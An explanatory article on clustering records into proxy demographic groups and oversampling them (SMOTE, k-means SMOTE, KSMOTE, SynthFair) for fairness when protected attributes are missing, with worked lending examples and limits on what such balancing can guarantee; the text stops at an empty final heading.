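# Clustering to create proxy demographic groups before oversampling: what it can and cannot guarantee

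## What problem is the method meant to solve?

Clustering to create proxy demographic groups is meant to produce a machine-learning model that works about equally well for real groups, such as men and women, when the training data do not record race, sex or another protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic on which law or policy forbids or limits unequal treatment. A program first sorts the records into clusters of similar records. The developer then treats each cluster as if it were a demographic group (a "pseudo-group") and oversamples the smaller clusters, adding copies of their records or synthetic records that resemble them, until the clusters are balanced.

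Suppose a lender trains a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. Its files record income, debts, postcode and occupation, but not race or sex. The model may reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men, but the lender cannot check this without data on applicants' sex. Most methods for correcting such a model also need that data. A hospital that uses a model to pick patients for extra care can have the same problem.

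Tomar (2025) writes in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* that most institutions that run fairness audits lack complete demographic data. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2024) point out in *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* that often nobody asked for the data, or the form made the question optional. Privacy law restricts the collection of some attributes, and some people decline to answer. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, mention job applicants who withhold their sex because they fear discrimination in a field dominated by the other sex.

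A model can discriminate by a demographic attribute it isn't given, because other features can reveal that attribute. Where people of the same origin live near one another, zip code is a proxy for race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this a redundant encoding and rejects "fairness through unawareness" because of it.

### Four measures of unequal treatment

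Suppose the lender could learn each applicant's group and who would have repaid. The invented figures below cover 150 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 50 |
| Would repay | 60 | 20 |
| Approvals among those who would repay | 48 | 14 |
| Would default | 40 | 30 |
| Approvals among those who would default | 12 | 3 |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between groups in the share of people who get the positive prediction, here an approval. The model approves 60 of 100 people in group A (60%) and 17 of 50 in group B (34%), so the gap is 26 percentage points.

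The *equal opportunity gap* is the difference between two groups' true positive rates, the share of would-be repayers who are approved. In one group 48 of 60 are approved (80%) and in the other 14 of 20 (70%), so the gap is 10 points. The measure leaves out everyone who would default.

The *equalised odds gap* takes in the false positive rate as well, which is the share of approvals among people who would default. That rate is 12 of 40 (30%) in group A and 3 of 30 (10%) in group B, a difference of 20 points. Hardt and his co-authors defined equalised odds as a condition, namely that both rates match across groups, and later authors have turned the condition into a number in more than one way. Tomar takes the larger of the two differences,

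$$\max\{\,|\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{TPR}_B|,\ |\mathrm{FPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_B|\,\},$$

which gives 20 points here. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add the two differences together, which gives 30. A reader who compares equalised odds figures from two papers should check which formula each one uses.

*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The model correctly classifies 76 of the 100 people in group A (48 approvals and 28 refusals), and 41 of the 50 in group B, or 82%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore 76%, a little below the overall accuracy of 78%.

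Which group appears worse off depends on the measure. Creditworthy people in group B get fewer loans than creditworthy people in group A, yet the model is less accurate for group A because it approves so many applicants from that group who would default. In the table, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, so a model that made no mistakes would still show a demographic parity gap of 20 points, while its other two gaps would be zero. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity partly for this reason. They also note that a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match, and that this can easily happen when there is little training data for one of the groups.

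### The data on which researchers test

All four measures need the group column. To test a method that works without the column, researchers take a dataset that has one, hide it during training and bring it back to score the result. Four datasets recur:

- **Adult**: 48,842 people from the 1994 US census; the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- **COMPAS**: 7,214 criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida; the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years.
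- **LSAC**, also known as Law School: 20,798 students from a 1991 survey of US law schools; the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam.
- **CelebA**: photographs of celebrities' faces; a common task is to tell blond from dark hair.

The sizes of the first three come from Le Quy and colleagues. The datasets differ considerably in difficulty and quality. *Reranking individuals* (2024) describes the law student data as covering 163 law schools and reports that about 89% of the students passed, whereas in COMPAS nearly as many people reoffended as did not. COMPAS is named after a risk score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the score wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, a gap in false positive rates. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025) uses the COMPAS data but warns that they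 contain measurement errors and are distant from real outcomes in criminal justice. Even so, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) still relies on Adult and COMPAS for four of its six tests.

### Class imbalance and group imbalance

Oversampling began as a way to correct class imbalance, which means unequal numbers of records per outcome label. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2002) used mammography data with 10,923 normal examples and 260 abnormal ones. A program that labels every example normal would be almost 98% accurate on this data but would miss every abnormal one.

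Group imbalance means unequal numbers of records per demographic group. A dataset can have group imbalance without class imbalance, or the reverse. The lender's table has nearly balanced classes, with 80 people who would repay and 70 who would not, but group A is twice the size of group B.

A model can do badly on a rare group even when its average accuracy is high. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image network on the CelebA hair-colour task and split the photographs into four groups by hair colour and sex. Accuracy on new photographs was 94.8% overall but 41.1% for the worst group. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, so a developer who checked only those images would have missed the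 problem.

Correcting class imbalance can make group imbalance worse. In the version of the Adult dataset used in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), women are 32% of the records. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners, so only about one high earner in seven is a woman. If a developer copies high earners at random until they make up half the training set, most of the copies are of men, and the share of women falls from 32% to about 26%. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) reports the same side effect from SMOTE on Adult. In a bank marketing example from *Preventing Discriminatory Decision-making in Evolving Data Streams* (2023), random oversampling added 11,788 positive records, of which 15% came from the disadvantaged group.

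*Fair class balancing* (Yan, Kao and Ferrara, 2020) showed on real data that common balancing techniques can make models less fair. A developer whose data records each person's group can avoid this by balancing classes and groups together. Fair-SMOTE, the method that *Bias in Machine Learning Software* proposes, adds synthetic records until the advantaged and disadvantaged groups have equal numbers of positive and negative examples. *Fair class balancing* addresses the harder case, where the developer lacks group data, by proposing a method that uses no information about protected attributes.

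How much balancing can achieve depends on whether under-representation is the cause of the model's unfairness. Ceccon and colleagues removed some or all members of the disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Under-representation led to less discrimination than the literature usually assumes. Label bias, where the recorded outcomes are themselves skewed against a group, did more damage, especially in combination with features that reveal the protected attribute. Arrest records, for example, are skewed when the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Oversampling does not repair such labels, because a copied record keeps its wrong label.

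### Random oversampling and SMOTE

Random oversampling is the simplest way to enlarge a small class or group. It copies randomly chosen records from that group, but the copies add no new information. Chawla and colleagues describe the effect on a decision tree, a model that cuts the data into rectangular regions. As copies accumulate, the tree's rectangles shrink around the few original points. The tree then fits those records closely but handles new ones poorly, which is called overfitting.

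SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) makes new records instead. The procedure takes a record $x_i$ from the class that needs enlarging, finds its nearest neighbours within the same class (five, in the original version), picks one of them, $x_j$, at random, and places a synthetic record somewhere on the straight line between the two:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad \lambda \text{ drawn uniformly from } 0 \text{ to } 1.$$

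Suppose a borrower has an income of 30,000 and debts of 10,000, and a neighbour has an income of 40,000 and debts of 14,000. If the value drawn for $\lambda$ is 0.25, the synthetic borrower has an income of 32,500 and debts of 11,000. On the mammography data, adding synthetic cases like this one produced smaller trees than heavy copying did, and those trees correctly classified more of the rare class.

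In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) count more than 34,000 works that cite the method. But they report that, in independent studies of tabular data, its gains shrink when the developer uses a strong learning algorithm and tunes the decision threshold, the score above which the model predicts "yes". These studies also find that resampling harms calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Calibration matters to a lender that prices loans by predicted risk.

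SMOTE needs a label that identifies which records belong together. The outcome serves as that label when correcting class imbalance, but correcting group imbalance would require the protected attribute, which the lender does not have.

### k-means, and the hope behind the method

Clustering produces labels from the features alone. The best-known technique is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, $k$, and the aim is to divide the records into clusters $S_1,\dots,S_k$ so as to make this sum as small as possible:

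$$\sum_{c=1}^{k}\ \sum_{i\in S_c} \lVert x_i-\mu_c\rVert^2 .$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the centre of cluster $c$, which is the average of its records, and $\lVert x_i-\mu_c\rVert^2$ is the squared distance from record $i$ to that centre. Suppose there are four incomes of 20, 22, 40 and 44 (in thousands) and $k=2$. Grouping 20 with 22 and 40 with 44 puts the centres at 21 and 42, and the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. Putting 20 in one cluster and the other three incomes in the other would give a sum of about 275.

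Finding the best division is too slow for large datasets, so programs approximate it, usually with Lloyd's algorithm. Starting from an initial division, the algorithm moves each centre to the average of its records, then reassigns every record to its nearest centre, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between records and their centres or leaves it unchanged. The result may be what *Local Search k-means++ with Foresight* (2024) calls a local optimum rather than the best division, so two runs from different starting points can return different clusters. *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions* (Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) proves that for very noisy data with a great many features, almost any starting division is already a stopping point, so the algorithm returns it unchanged.

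Nothing in the sum refers to race, sex or age, but the hope is that the features correlate with demographic group anyway. If people in the same group tend to have similar postcodes, jobs and incomes, nearby records may often belong to the same group. Each cluster may then consist largely of one group, and balancing the clusters may roughly balance the groups. The method therefore relies on the same redundant encodings that defeat "fairness through unawareness". Wang and colleagues, who describe a method of this kind called KSMOTE, warn that the clusters are not guaranteed to reflect the demographic groups of interest.

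In the Adult dataset, for example, long working hours are strongly associated with being male. About two-thirds of the people are men, but Le Quy and colleagues find roughly seven men for every woman among those who work more than 40 hours a week. A cluster of exactly those people would be a reasonable proxy for "men", though about one in eight of its members would be a woman.

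## How are clusters turned into groups and then balanced?

A developer who wants to use clusters in place of recorded groups works through six steps.

1. Choose the features and put them on a common scale. k-means works with distances, so a feature with large numbers outweighs the rest. If the lender enters income in dollars and age in years, a difference of 1,000 dollars adds 1,000,000 to the squared distance between two applicants, while a difference of 40 years adds 1,600. The usual remedy is to standardise each feature, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If those deviations are 20,000 dollars and 12 years, the same two differences add 0.0025 and about 11. Categories such as occupation must also become numbers, usually one column of zeros and ones per category, so a feature with many categories takes up many columns. Hattatoğlu, Qahtan and colleagues,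 in *SynthFair*, dropped native country from Adult and the description of the charge from COMPAS for this reason. The outcome should stay out of the clustering. Otherwise the clusters tend to separate people who repaid from people who defaulted, whatever group they belong to.

2. Cluster the records. The developer has to pick the number of clusters, and the data do not reveal how many demographic groups there are. A common approach is to try several numbers and score each result. The silhouette score compares a record's average distance $a$ to the other members of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the members of the nearest other cluster, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Values near 1 mean that the record sits well inside its cluster. A high average score is a sign of compact, well-separated clusters, but those clusters may have nothing to do with race or sex.

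3. Label each record with the number of its cluster, which serves as its pseudo-group. k-means puts every record in exactly one cluster. Fuzzy c-means, the technique in *SynthFair*, instead gives each record a degree of membership in every cluster, and the degrees add up to 1. A developer who uses it can assign each record to its strongest cluster.

4. Choose what to equalise: the sizes of the clusters, the outcomes within them, or both.

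5. Oversample until the training data meet that target. The developer should set the test records aside beforehand, because a copy of a test record in the training data would make the model look better than it is. Plain SMOTE suits numerical features only, since there is no occupation a quarter of the way from nurse to driver. A variant gives the synthetic record the commonest category among the neighbours.

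6. Train the model on the enlarged data. Any learning algorithm will do. The model does not need the cluster labels, so the lender can score a new applicant without working out which cluster that person belongs to.

In step 1, the developer can choose features with a particular protected attribute in mind. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, picked out age, relationship and marital status as the features in the Adult dataset most closely related to sex. Their method doesn't use clusters, but a developer worried about sex discrimination could cluster on the same three features.

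### Three meanings of "balanced"

Suppose the lender has 120 past borrowers and k-means has split them into clusters of 90 and 30. The table shows the training data under each of the three targets in step 4.

| | Cluster 1, repaid | Cluster 1, defaulted | Cluster 2, repaid | Cluster 2, defaulted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 60 | 30 | 6 | 24 | 120 |
| Equal cluster sizes | 60 | 30 | 18 | 72 | 180 |
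| Equal classes within each cluster | 60 | 60 | 24 | 24 | 168 |
| Equal cells | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

To get *equal cluster sizes*, the lender triples cluster 2. Random copying roughly preserves the mix of outcomes, so the repayment rate remains 67% in one cluster and 20% in the other. The model is trained on more examples from cluster 2 but still learns that people like them seldom repay. Tripling the cluster also changes the overall class balance, from 66 repayers and 54 defaulters to 78 repayers and 102 defaulters. A model trained on the enlarged data will tend to underestimate how often people repay.

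*Oversampling for Imbalanced Learning Based on K-Means and SMOTE* (Last, Douzas and Bacao, 2017) describes an early method with this target, which Santos and colleagues published in 2015. The method applies SMOTE inside small clusters regardless of the outcome. The two parents of a synthetic record may therefore have different outcomes, and if they do, the new record takes the label of the nearer parent. Last and colleagues note that the method cannot correct class imbalance.

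To get *equal classes within each cluster*, the lender adds 30 defaulters to cluster 1 and 18 repayers to cluster 2. Half of each cluster has now repaid, so a person's cluster no longer helps predict the outcome in the training data. Cluster 1 is still two and a half times as large as cluster 2.

A theoretical argument supports this target when the data record the real groups. *FairBalance* (2021) reports that, if the developer leaves the normal training procedure unchanged, a model can reach equalised odds only if the classes have the same distribution in every demographic group. The method equalises these distributions by weighting records instead of adding more. In the lender's cluster 2, each repayer would count four times as much as each defaulter. But meeting this condition may not be enough to reach equalised odds, and a lender that balances its clusters has met it only for those clusters,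 not necessarily for the real groups.

*Equal cells* means that every combination of cluster and outcome has the same number of records. This meets both of the other targets, but the lender has to double the data by adding 120 records, and 54 of those are generated from the six repayers in cluster 2. Each of the six has only five possible neighbours, so with SMOTE's usual setting all 54 synthetic records lie on the 15 lines that join the six points. If one of the six is recorded as a repayer only because of a clerical error, the synthetic records generated from that person repeat the error.

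*Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How* (2022) compares ways of oversampling for models of student success. When the smallest class has fewer than ten members, the procedure enlarges the second smallest instead, because repeating the same few records adds noise. The paper also offers milder options, such as raising each class only to the size of the next larger one. Another option combines clusters of student behaviour with recorded gender. It first equalises the genders within each cluster, then equalises the clusters. In the paper's example, the first step gives 12 of each gender in one cluster and 6 of each in the other, so one cluster is still twice the size of the other until the second step.

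Fair-SMOTE also equalises cells, but its cells combine an outcome with a recorded group. *Fair Oversampling Technique using Heterogeneous Clusters* (2023) does the same. It calls these cells "clusters", but they are built from known groups and classes, so the paper does not test pseudo-groups.

### Fair class balancing, later called KSMOTE

Fair class balancing, which Yan and colleagues published in 2020, made pseudo-groups known in fairness research. Their warning about common balancing techniques is supported by *Bias in Machine Learning Software*, where random oversampling, SMOTE and k-means SMOTE all raised the bias scores on the Adult dataset. Yan and colleagues report in their abstract that their method predicts accurately and improves fairness, but later tests by other researchers were less favourable.

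It is less clear what KSMOTE does after forming the clusters, because later papers disagree. *SynthFair* lists it among the methods that alter the training data, and describes it as balancing the classes without considering demographic subgroups. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes it as deriving pseudo-groups and using them for regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Zhao and colleagues give both accounts in one paper. In their review of earlier work, they write that Yan's team pre-processes the data by clustering, but in their list of competing methods they describe KSMOTE as regularising the model to be fair across the pseudo-groups.

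These are different procedures. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a fairness penalty for data that record the protected attribute:

$$R=\Big|\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\bar s)(\hat y_i-\bar y)\Big| .$$

Here $s_i$ is the group of person $i$, coded 0 or 1, $\hat y_i$ is the model's predicted probability of a positive outcome, and $\bar s$ and $\bar y$ are their averages. Replacing $s_i$ with a pseudo-group turns this into a penalty across clusters. For two clusters, $R$ equals $n\,p(1-p)$ times the difference between their average predictions, where $p$ is the share of people in one cluster. With the lender's original 120 records, $p$ is 0.75. If the model gives cluster 1 an average repayment probability of 0.65 and cluster 2 an average of 0.25, then $R$ is 120 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 9. Training with this penalty pushes the two averages together but doesn't change the records, so cluster 2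 still has six repayers.

The evidence favours the account in which the method changes the data. The paper's title refers to class balancing, and its abstract presents the method as a response to the failings of common balancing techniques. Neither mentions a penalty. Of the three targets, equal classes within each cluster seems the closest match to the name and to the description in *SynthFair*, though equal cells would also fit both. The papers that mention regularisation may be describing their own use of the clusters. The matter is not settled, and the released code, linked from Yan's web page, is a better starting point for reproducing the method than the later summaries.

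Test results labelled "KSMOTE" may not all concern the same algorithm. *Learning Fair Models without Sensitive Attributes* (2022) calls the method of Yan and colleagues "KMeans SMOTE", which is the name of a different algorithm by Last and colleagues. *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation* says that its KSMOTE results come from the original authors' code, but it links to imbalanced-learn, a general resampling library, so its researchers may have run k-means SMOTE by mistake.

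### Clustering to keep synthetic records realistic

k-means SMOTE combines the same two ingredients as fair class balancing but has a different purpose, namely to correct class imbalance without creating misleading records. Suppose one defaulter sits among many borrowers who repaid, perhaps through a recording error. SMOTE may join this person to other defaulters some distance away and place synthetic defaulters in a region where nearly everyone repays. Last and colleagues call such records noise. They also wanted to help rare subtypes within the rare class. In their example, most credit card fraud takes place outside the cardholder's home country, and the remaining cases fall into many small types, such as unusually large payments or payments at odd hours. Ordinary SMOTE picks its starting records at random, so it mostly enlarges the common type.

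Clustering data to deal with these subtypes predates its use in fairness research. Last and his co-authors trace one version to Jo and Japkowicz in 2004, who copied records within clusters until the clusters in each class were the same size and the two classes were also equal in size.

k-means SMOTE clusters all the records and then computes a ratio for each cluster,

$$\frac{\text{records of the common class}+1}{\text{records of the rare class}+1}.$$

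By default, k-means SMOTE keeps only the clusters in which the rare class makes up at least half of the records. It then applies SMOTE to the rare class inside those clusters, creating more synthetic records where the existing rare-class records are sparse. The survey *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025) incorrectly states that the synthetic records go to clusters where the rare class is outnumbered.

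k-means SMOTE can balance the classes while leaving the pseudo-groups unbalanced, as it does with the lender's original 120 records. Defaulters are the rare class, with 54 records against 66. The ratio is 61/31, or about 2, in cluster 1 and 7/25, or about 0.3, in cluster 2, so k-means SMOTE adds all 12 missing defaulters to cluster 2. The classes now have 66 records each, but the clusters are still unequal in size, and the repayment rate in cluster 2 has dropped from 20% to 14%. If cluster 2 consisted mainly of women, the training data would now link being a woman with default more strongly than before.

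Something similar may explain why k-means SMOTE raised the bias scores on Adult. High earners are the rare class there and most of them are men, so the clusters that pass the filter probably contain mostly men. Last and colleagues tested their method on 71 datasets and found that it consistently beat other popular oversampling methods, but they measured classification performance, which can improve while the gaps between groups widen.

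### Clustering when the groups are already known

COSCFair and SynthFair also combine clustering with oversampling, and they do aim at fairness between groups. But both require data that record the protected attributes, so their results are not evidence that pseudo-groups work. Hattatoğlu (2021) proposed COSCFair, short for "Clustering and OverSampling for Fair Classification", in a master's thesis, *Fairness in Machine Learning*. Hattatoglu, Khwaileh and colleagues explain in *COSCFair* that the clusters are meant to improve the synthetic records. Two women in the same small subgroup might be a student of 20 and a manager of 60, and a record halfway between them may resemble nobody. This is less likely if SMOTE only interpolates between records in the same cluster.

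SynthFair follows the same plan. It records each person's subgroup, such as younger women or older men, and removes the protected attributes from the features before clustering. Hattatoğlu and colleagues choose the number of clusters by trying several values and comparing silhouette scores and a measure of how clear-cut the fuzzy memberships are. SMOTE then balances the real subgroups within each cluster. After that, the developer can pool the clusters and train one model, or train one model per cluster. With separate models, a new person's prediction can come from the model for the nearest cluster or, as Hattatoğlu and colleagues recommend, from an average that gives more weight to the models for the clusters the person most resembles. Unlike the pseudo-group procedure, the versions with separate models need the clusters at prediction time as well as in training.

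The SynthFair tests include the German credit data, which cover 1,000 loan applicants, with age and sex as the protected attributes. Without correction, logistic regression, a simple standard model, had an equalised odds gap of 0.252 between the most and least privileged subgroups. SynthFair reduced the gap to 0.022, while accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.3%. The least privileged subgroup's rate of positive predictions rose from 63% to 91% of the most privileged subgroup's rate.

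That comparison overstates SynthFair's benefit because its results come from random forests, a different learning algorithm that averages many decision trees. Random forests with no correction already had a gap of 0.112 on these data, so more than half of the improvement came from the change of algorithm. The comparison on COMPAS has the same flaw. There, the gap fell from 0.481 to 0.151 and accuracy fell from 67.7% to 62.7%.

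The clustering's contribution is also doubtful. Hattatoğlu and colleagues tried a version that equalises the subgroups without clusters, using a neural network to generate the synthetic people. On the German data with logistic regression, this version had a smaller gap than the clustered version with weighted averaging (0.014 against 0.021) and higher accuracy (79.3% against 68.5%). With random forests, the clustered version had the smaller gap (0.016 against 0.068) and the higher accuracy. The researchers prefer the clustered version because the neural network takes a lot of computation to train and gave inconsistent results on the other datasets.

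## What does balancing clusters do to the real groups?

A developer who oversamples clusters decides how much of the training data each cluster makes up. The effect on the real groups depends on who is in the clusters, which the developer cannot see. Suppose cluster $k$ makes up a share $q_k$ of the training data after random oversampling. Random copying leaves the mix of people inside a cluster the same on average, so if a fraction $P(a\mid k)$ of the cluster belonged to group $a$ before, about the same fraction does afterwards. The group's share of the whole training set is then

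$$\text{share of group } a=\sum_k q_k\,P(a\mid k).$$

After clusters are balanced, a group's share of the training data is a weighted average of its shares in the separate clusters, so it cannot exceed the group's share in the cluster where it is most common. If women make up 35% of that cluster, copying whole clusters can never bring them above 35% of the training data.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 people, 200 of them in group B. K-means has split the 1,000 into two clusters. In each row, the developer copies people from the smaller cluster until the two clusters are equal in size, so each has a weight of one half.

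| Clusters | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Share of B before | Share of B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 800 people, 40 from B (5%) | 200 people, 160 from B (80%) | 20% | 42.5% |
| Unrelated | 700 people, 140 from B (20%) | 300 people, 60 from B (20%) | 20% | 20% |
| Misaligned | 700 people, 175 from B (25%) | 300 people, 25 from B (8.3%) | 20% | 16.7% |

Balancing the clusters more than doubles group B's share if the clusters align with the real groups. If the clusters are unrelated to the groups, balancing only adds copies and leaves group B's share unchanged. If they are misaligned, balancing makes group B rarer. This could happen if the smaller cluster consisted of people with unusually high incomes, nearly all from group A.

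With two clusters, the change in group B's share is

$$\left(\tfrac12-p\right)\big(P(B\mid \text{smaller})-P(B\mid \text{larger})\big),$$

where $p$ is the smaller cluster's original share of the records. The first factor is never negative, so balancing helps group B's numbers only if B is more common in the smaller cluster. The developer knows $p$ but has no data on the second factor. A split of 700 and 300 looks the same whether the smaller cluster holds 25 people from group B or 150.

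Balancing even the aligned clusters does not bring group B to half of the data. The smaller cluster would have to make up 60% of the training set to do that, and the developer has no way of knowing this. Balancing also changes which members of group B the model learns from. The 160 in the smaller cluster now appear four times each, while the 40 in the larger cluster still appear once, so the share of group B's records that come from those 40 falls from one in five to one in 17. These 40 are the members whose features most resemble group A's, and a model that fits the other 160 better may not fit them any better.

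### Synthetic records have no group

The share formula counts copies of real people. SMOTE instead creates each synthetic record at a point between two people, so a record between a man and a woman has no sex. To bring the smaller aligned cluster from 200 records to 800, SMOTE would add 600 records. If a person's nearest neighbours were a random draw from the cluster, about 32% of the new records would lie between someone from group A and someone from group B. The 42.5% figure would then depend on a convention, such as counting each synthetic record under the person it started from.

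Even when both parents of a synthetic record come from the same real group, the record may not represent that group, because nobody in it has the record's combination of features and outcome. Intharah and colleagues describe theoretical work showing that SMOTE's synthetic points do not, in general, follow the distribution of the records they are meant to represent. Few of them fall near the edge of that distribution, so people who are unusual for their cluster gain little from the extra data.

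*Real Risks of Fake Data* (2024) warns that synthetic data can make a dataset look more diverse than it is ("diversity-washing") and can separate data from the people they represent. A lender that reported its balanced clusters as balanced demographics would be open to both criticisms.

### Balancing outcomes can widen a gap

Another possible target is equal classes within each cluster, but this can increase the difference between real groups in the training data. Suppose a cluster contains 100 people from group A, 50 with the positive outcome, and 100 from group B, 10 with the positive outcome. The cluster has 60 positive records and 140 negative ones, so the developer copies positive records at random until there are 140. This multiplies the number of positive records in each group by about 2.33.

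| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rate before | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 40 points |
| Positive rate after | 117 of 167 (70%) | 23 of 113 (20.6%) | 49.4 points |

As with the high earners in Adult, most of the copies come from the group that already had most of the positive records. The cluster's classes are now balanced, but a model trained on it is more likely than before to associate group A with the positive outcome. Group B's share of the cluster has also fallen, from 50% to 40.5%.

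Copying positive records multiplies the odds of a positive outcome by the same factor in both groups, so the ratio between the groups' odds stays at 9 to 1. For a fixed odds ratio, the gap in percentage points is largest when one rate is as far above 50% as the other is below it. With a ratio of 9 to 1, those rates are 75% and 25%, a gap of 50 points. When the positive outcome is rare in a cluster, balancing its classes tends to move the groups' rates toward this point, which widens the gap.

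The gap can also narrow. If a cluster has 900 people from group A with a positive rate of 30% and 100 from group B with a rate of 80%, balancing the classes moves the rates to about 44% and 88%, and the gap falls from 50 points to 44. A developer without group data cannot tell whether balancing has narrowed the gap. Balancing the outcomes separately within each real group, as FairBalance does with recorded groups, would remove the gap from the training data in either example.

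### Balanced data do not force equal decisions

The procedure does not require the trained model to treat the clusters equally, let alone the real groups. The lender from the earlier examples has one cluster in which 60 of 90 borrowers repaid and another in which 6 of 30 did. Suppose it balances the classes within each cluster and gets a model that works equally well in both, approving 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default. Among the original borrowers, this model would approve 54 of the 90 in the first cluster (60%) but only about 10 of the 30 in the second (32%). The approval rates differ because oversampling changed only the training data, not how often the borrowers in each cluster repay.

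A related problem can arise even when developers know the real groups. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated datasets in which 7% to 14% of people had the condition that a model should detect. They weighted the training records to make group and outcome statistically independent, as equal classes within each group would. This narrowed the gaps between the two groups in their rates of positive predictions and missed cases. But part of the improvement came from missing more cases in the group where the condition was more common. When that group was a minority, its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members, which accounted for roughly three-quarters of the narrowing in the miss-rate gap. Overall accuracy barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the extra missed cases. A hospital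 that balanced clusters could do the same harm to a real group concentrated in a cluster with a high rate of illness, and without group labels it could not measure it.

*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) distinguishes two causes of an equal opportunity gap, under-representation of a group and a lower rate of positive outcomes within it. In both cases the model fits its decision boundary mainly to other people, and under certain conditions it then misclassifies more of the disadvantaged group's positive cases. If the clusters match the real groups, equalizing their sizes addresses under-representation but does not change the group's rate of positive outcomes.

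There may also be no mix of groups that makes the model perform equally well on each. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) varied the proportions of real groups in intensive care data and measured how well the model ranked patients in each group. It found a proportion that equalised performance for only one of the sensitive attributes. For ethnicity and gender, the model did better on the same group whatever the proportions were. Clusters that matched the real groups perfectly would not have fixed this, since the researchers were already using the recorded groups.

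Balancing classes within each cluster also harms calibration differently in each cluster. In the lender's data, it changes the training repayment rate from 67% to 50% in one cluster and from 20% to 50% in the other, so the model will tend to underestimate repayment in the first and overestimate it in the second. Predictions for a real group concentrated in either cluster will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

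After random copying, the lender could in theory correct the scores. It copied the repayers in the second cluster until there were four times as many, so it can divide the predicted odds of repayment there by four, which turns a prediction of 50% back into 20%. But this also brings back the difference between the clusters that the balancing removed. This simple correction does not work with SMOTE. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) explains that SMOTE changes what the members of each class look like as well as how many there are.

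### If the rates were equal across clusters

Even if the model gives both clusters the same rate of positive predictions, perhaps because the developer added a penalty for differences, the rates for the real groups may still differ. How far apart they can be depends on cluster precision, which is the share of a cluster that belongs to a given real group, and cluster recall, which is the share of that group that falls in the cluster.

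For a cluster $C$ and a group $G$, the difference in positive rates has an upper limit:

$$\big|P(\hat Y=1\mid C)-P(\hat Y=1\mid G)\big|\ \le\ \mathrm{TV}(C,G)=1-\min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall}).$$

Here $\hat Y=1$ means a positive prediction, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference in approval rates that any yes-or-no rule could produce between the group and the cluster. If the cluster is larger than the group, the rule that separates them most approves exactly the members of the group. It approves 100% of the group and only the share of the cluster that belongs to the group, which is the precision, so the difference is 1 minus precision. If the cluster is smaller than the group, the rule that separates them most approves exactly the members of the cluster, and the difference is 1 minus recall.

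The formula assumes that every person can be distinguished from every other. A model with only a few features may not be able to do this, and the true limit is then lower.

In the aligned example, the smaller cluster and group B each have 200 people, 160 of whom are in both. Precision and recall are both 80%, so group B's positive rate can differ from the cluster's by up to 20 percentage points. The larger cluster and group A each have 800 people and share 760, so their rates can differ by up to 5 points. If the two clusters have the same positive rate, the rates of A and B can still differ by up to 20 + 5 = 25 points.

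A model can reach that limit. Suppose it approves half of each cluster. In the larger cluster, it approves 400 people, all from group A. In the smaller one, it approves 100 people: all 40 of the cluster's group A members and 60 from group B. In total, it approves 440 of the 800 people in group A (55%) and 60 of the 200 in group B (30%), but an audit by cluster would show perfect demographic parity because both clusters have the same approval rate.

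For the misaligned clusters, the bound doesn't limit the gap between the groups. Group B makes up only 25% of the larger cluster, so its positive rate could be 75 points away from that cluster's, and the smaller cluster is an even worse match. Group A's rate could be 34 points away from the larger cluster's. Those two distances add up to more than 100 points, the most that any two rates can differ. Here too, a model could approve 75% of each cluster by choosing 750 people from group A and nobody from group B. With the unrelated clusters, a model that approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B has a positive rate of 80% in both clusters.

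The limit for the equal opportunity gap follows from the same formula, but the developer has to compute precision and recall only among people whose true outcome is positive. A cluster that looks good overall can do much worse on this measure, because the loan applicants it misses may be the ones with the most to lose from an unfair model. Suppose that 60 of the 200 people in group B would repay, and that 30 of them are among the 40 that k-means put in the larger cluster. Recall for group B's repayers is then 50%, so their approval rate could differ by at least 50 percentage points from that of the repayers in the smaller cluster.

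### A range instead of an answer

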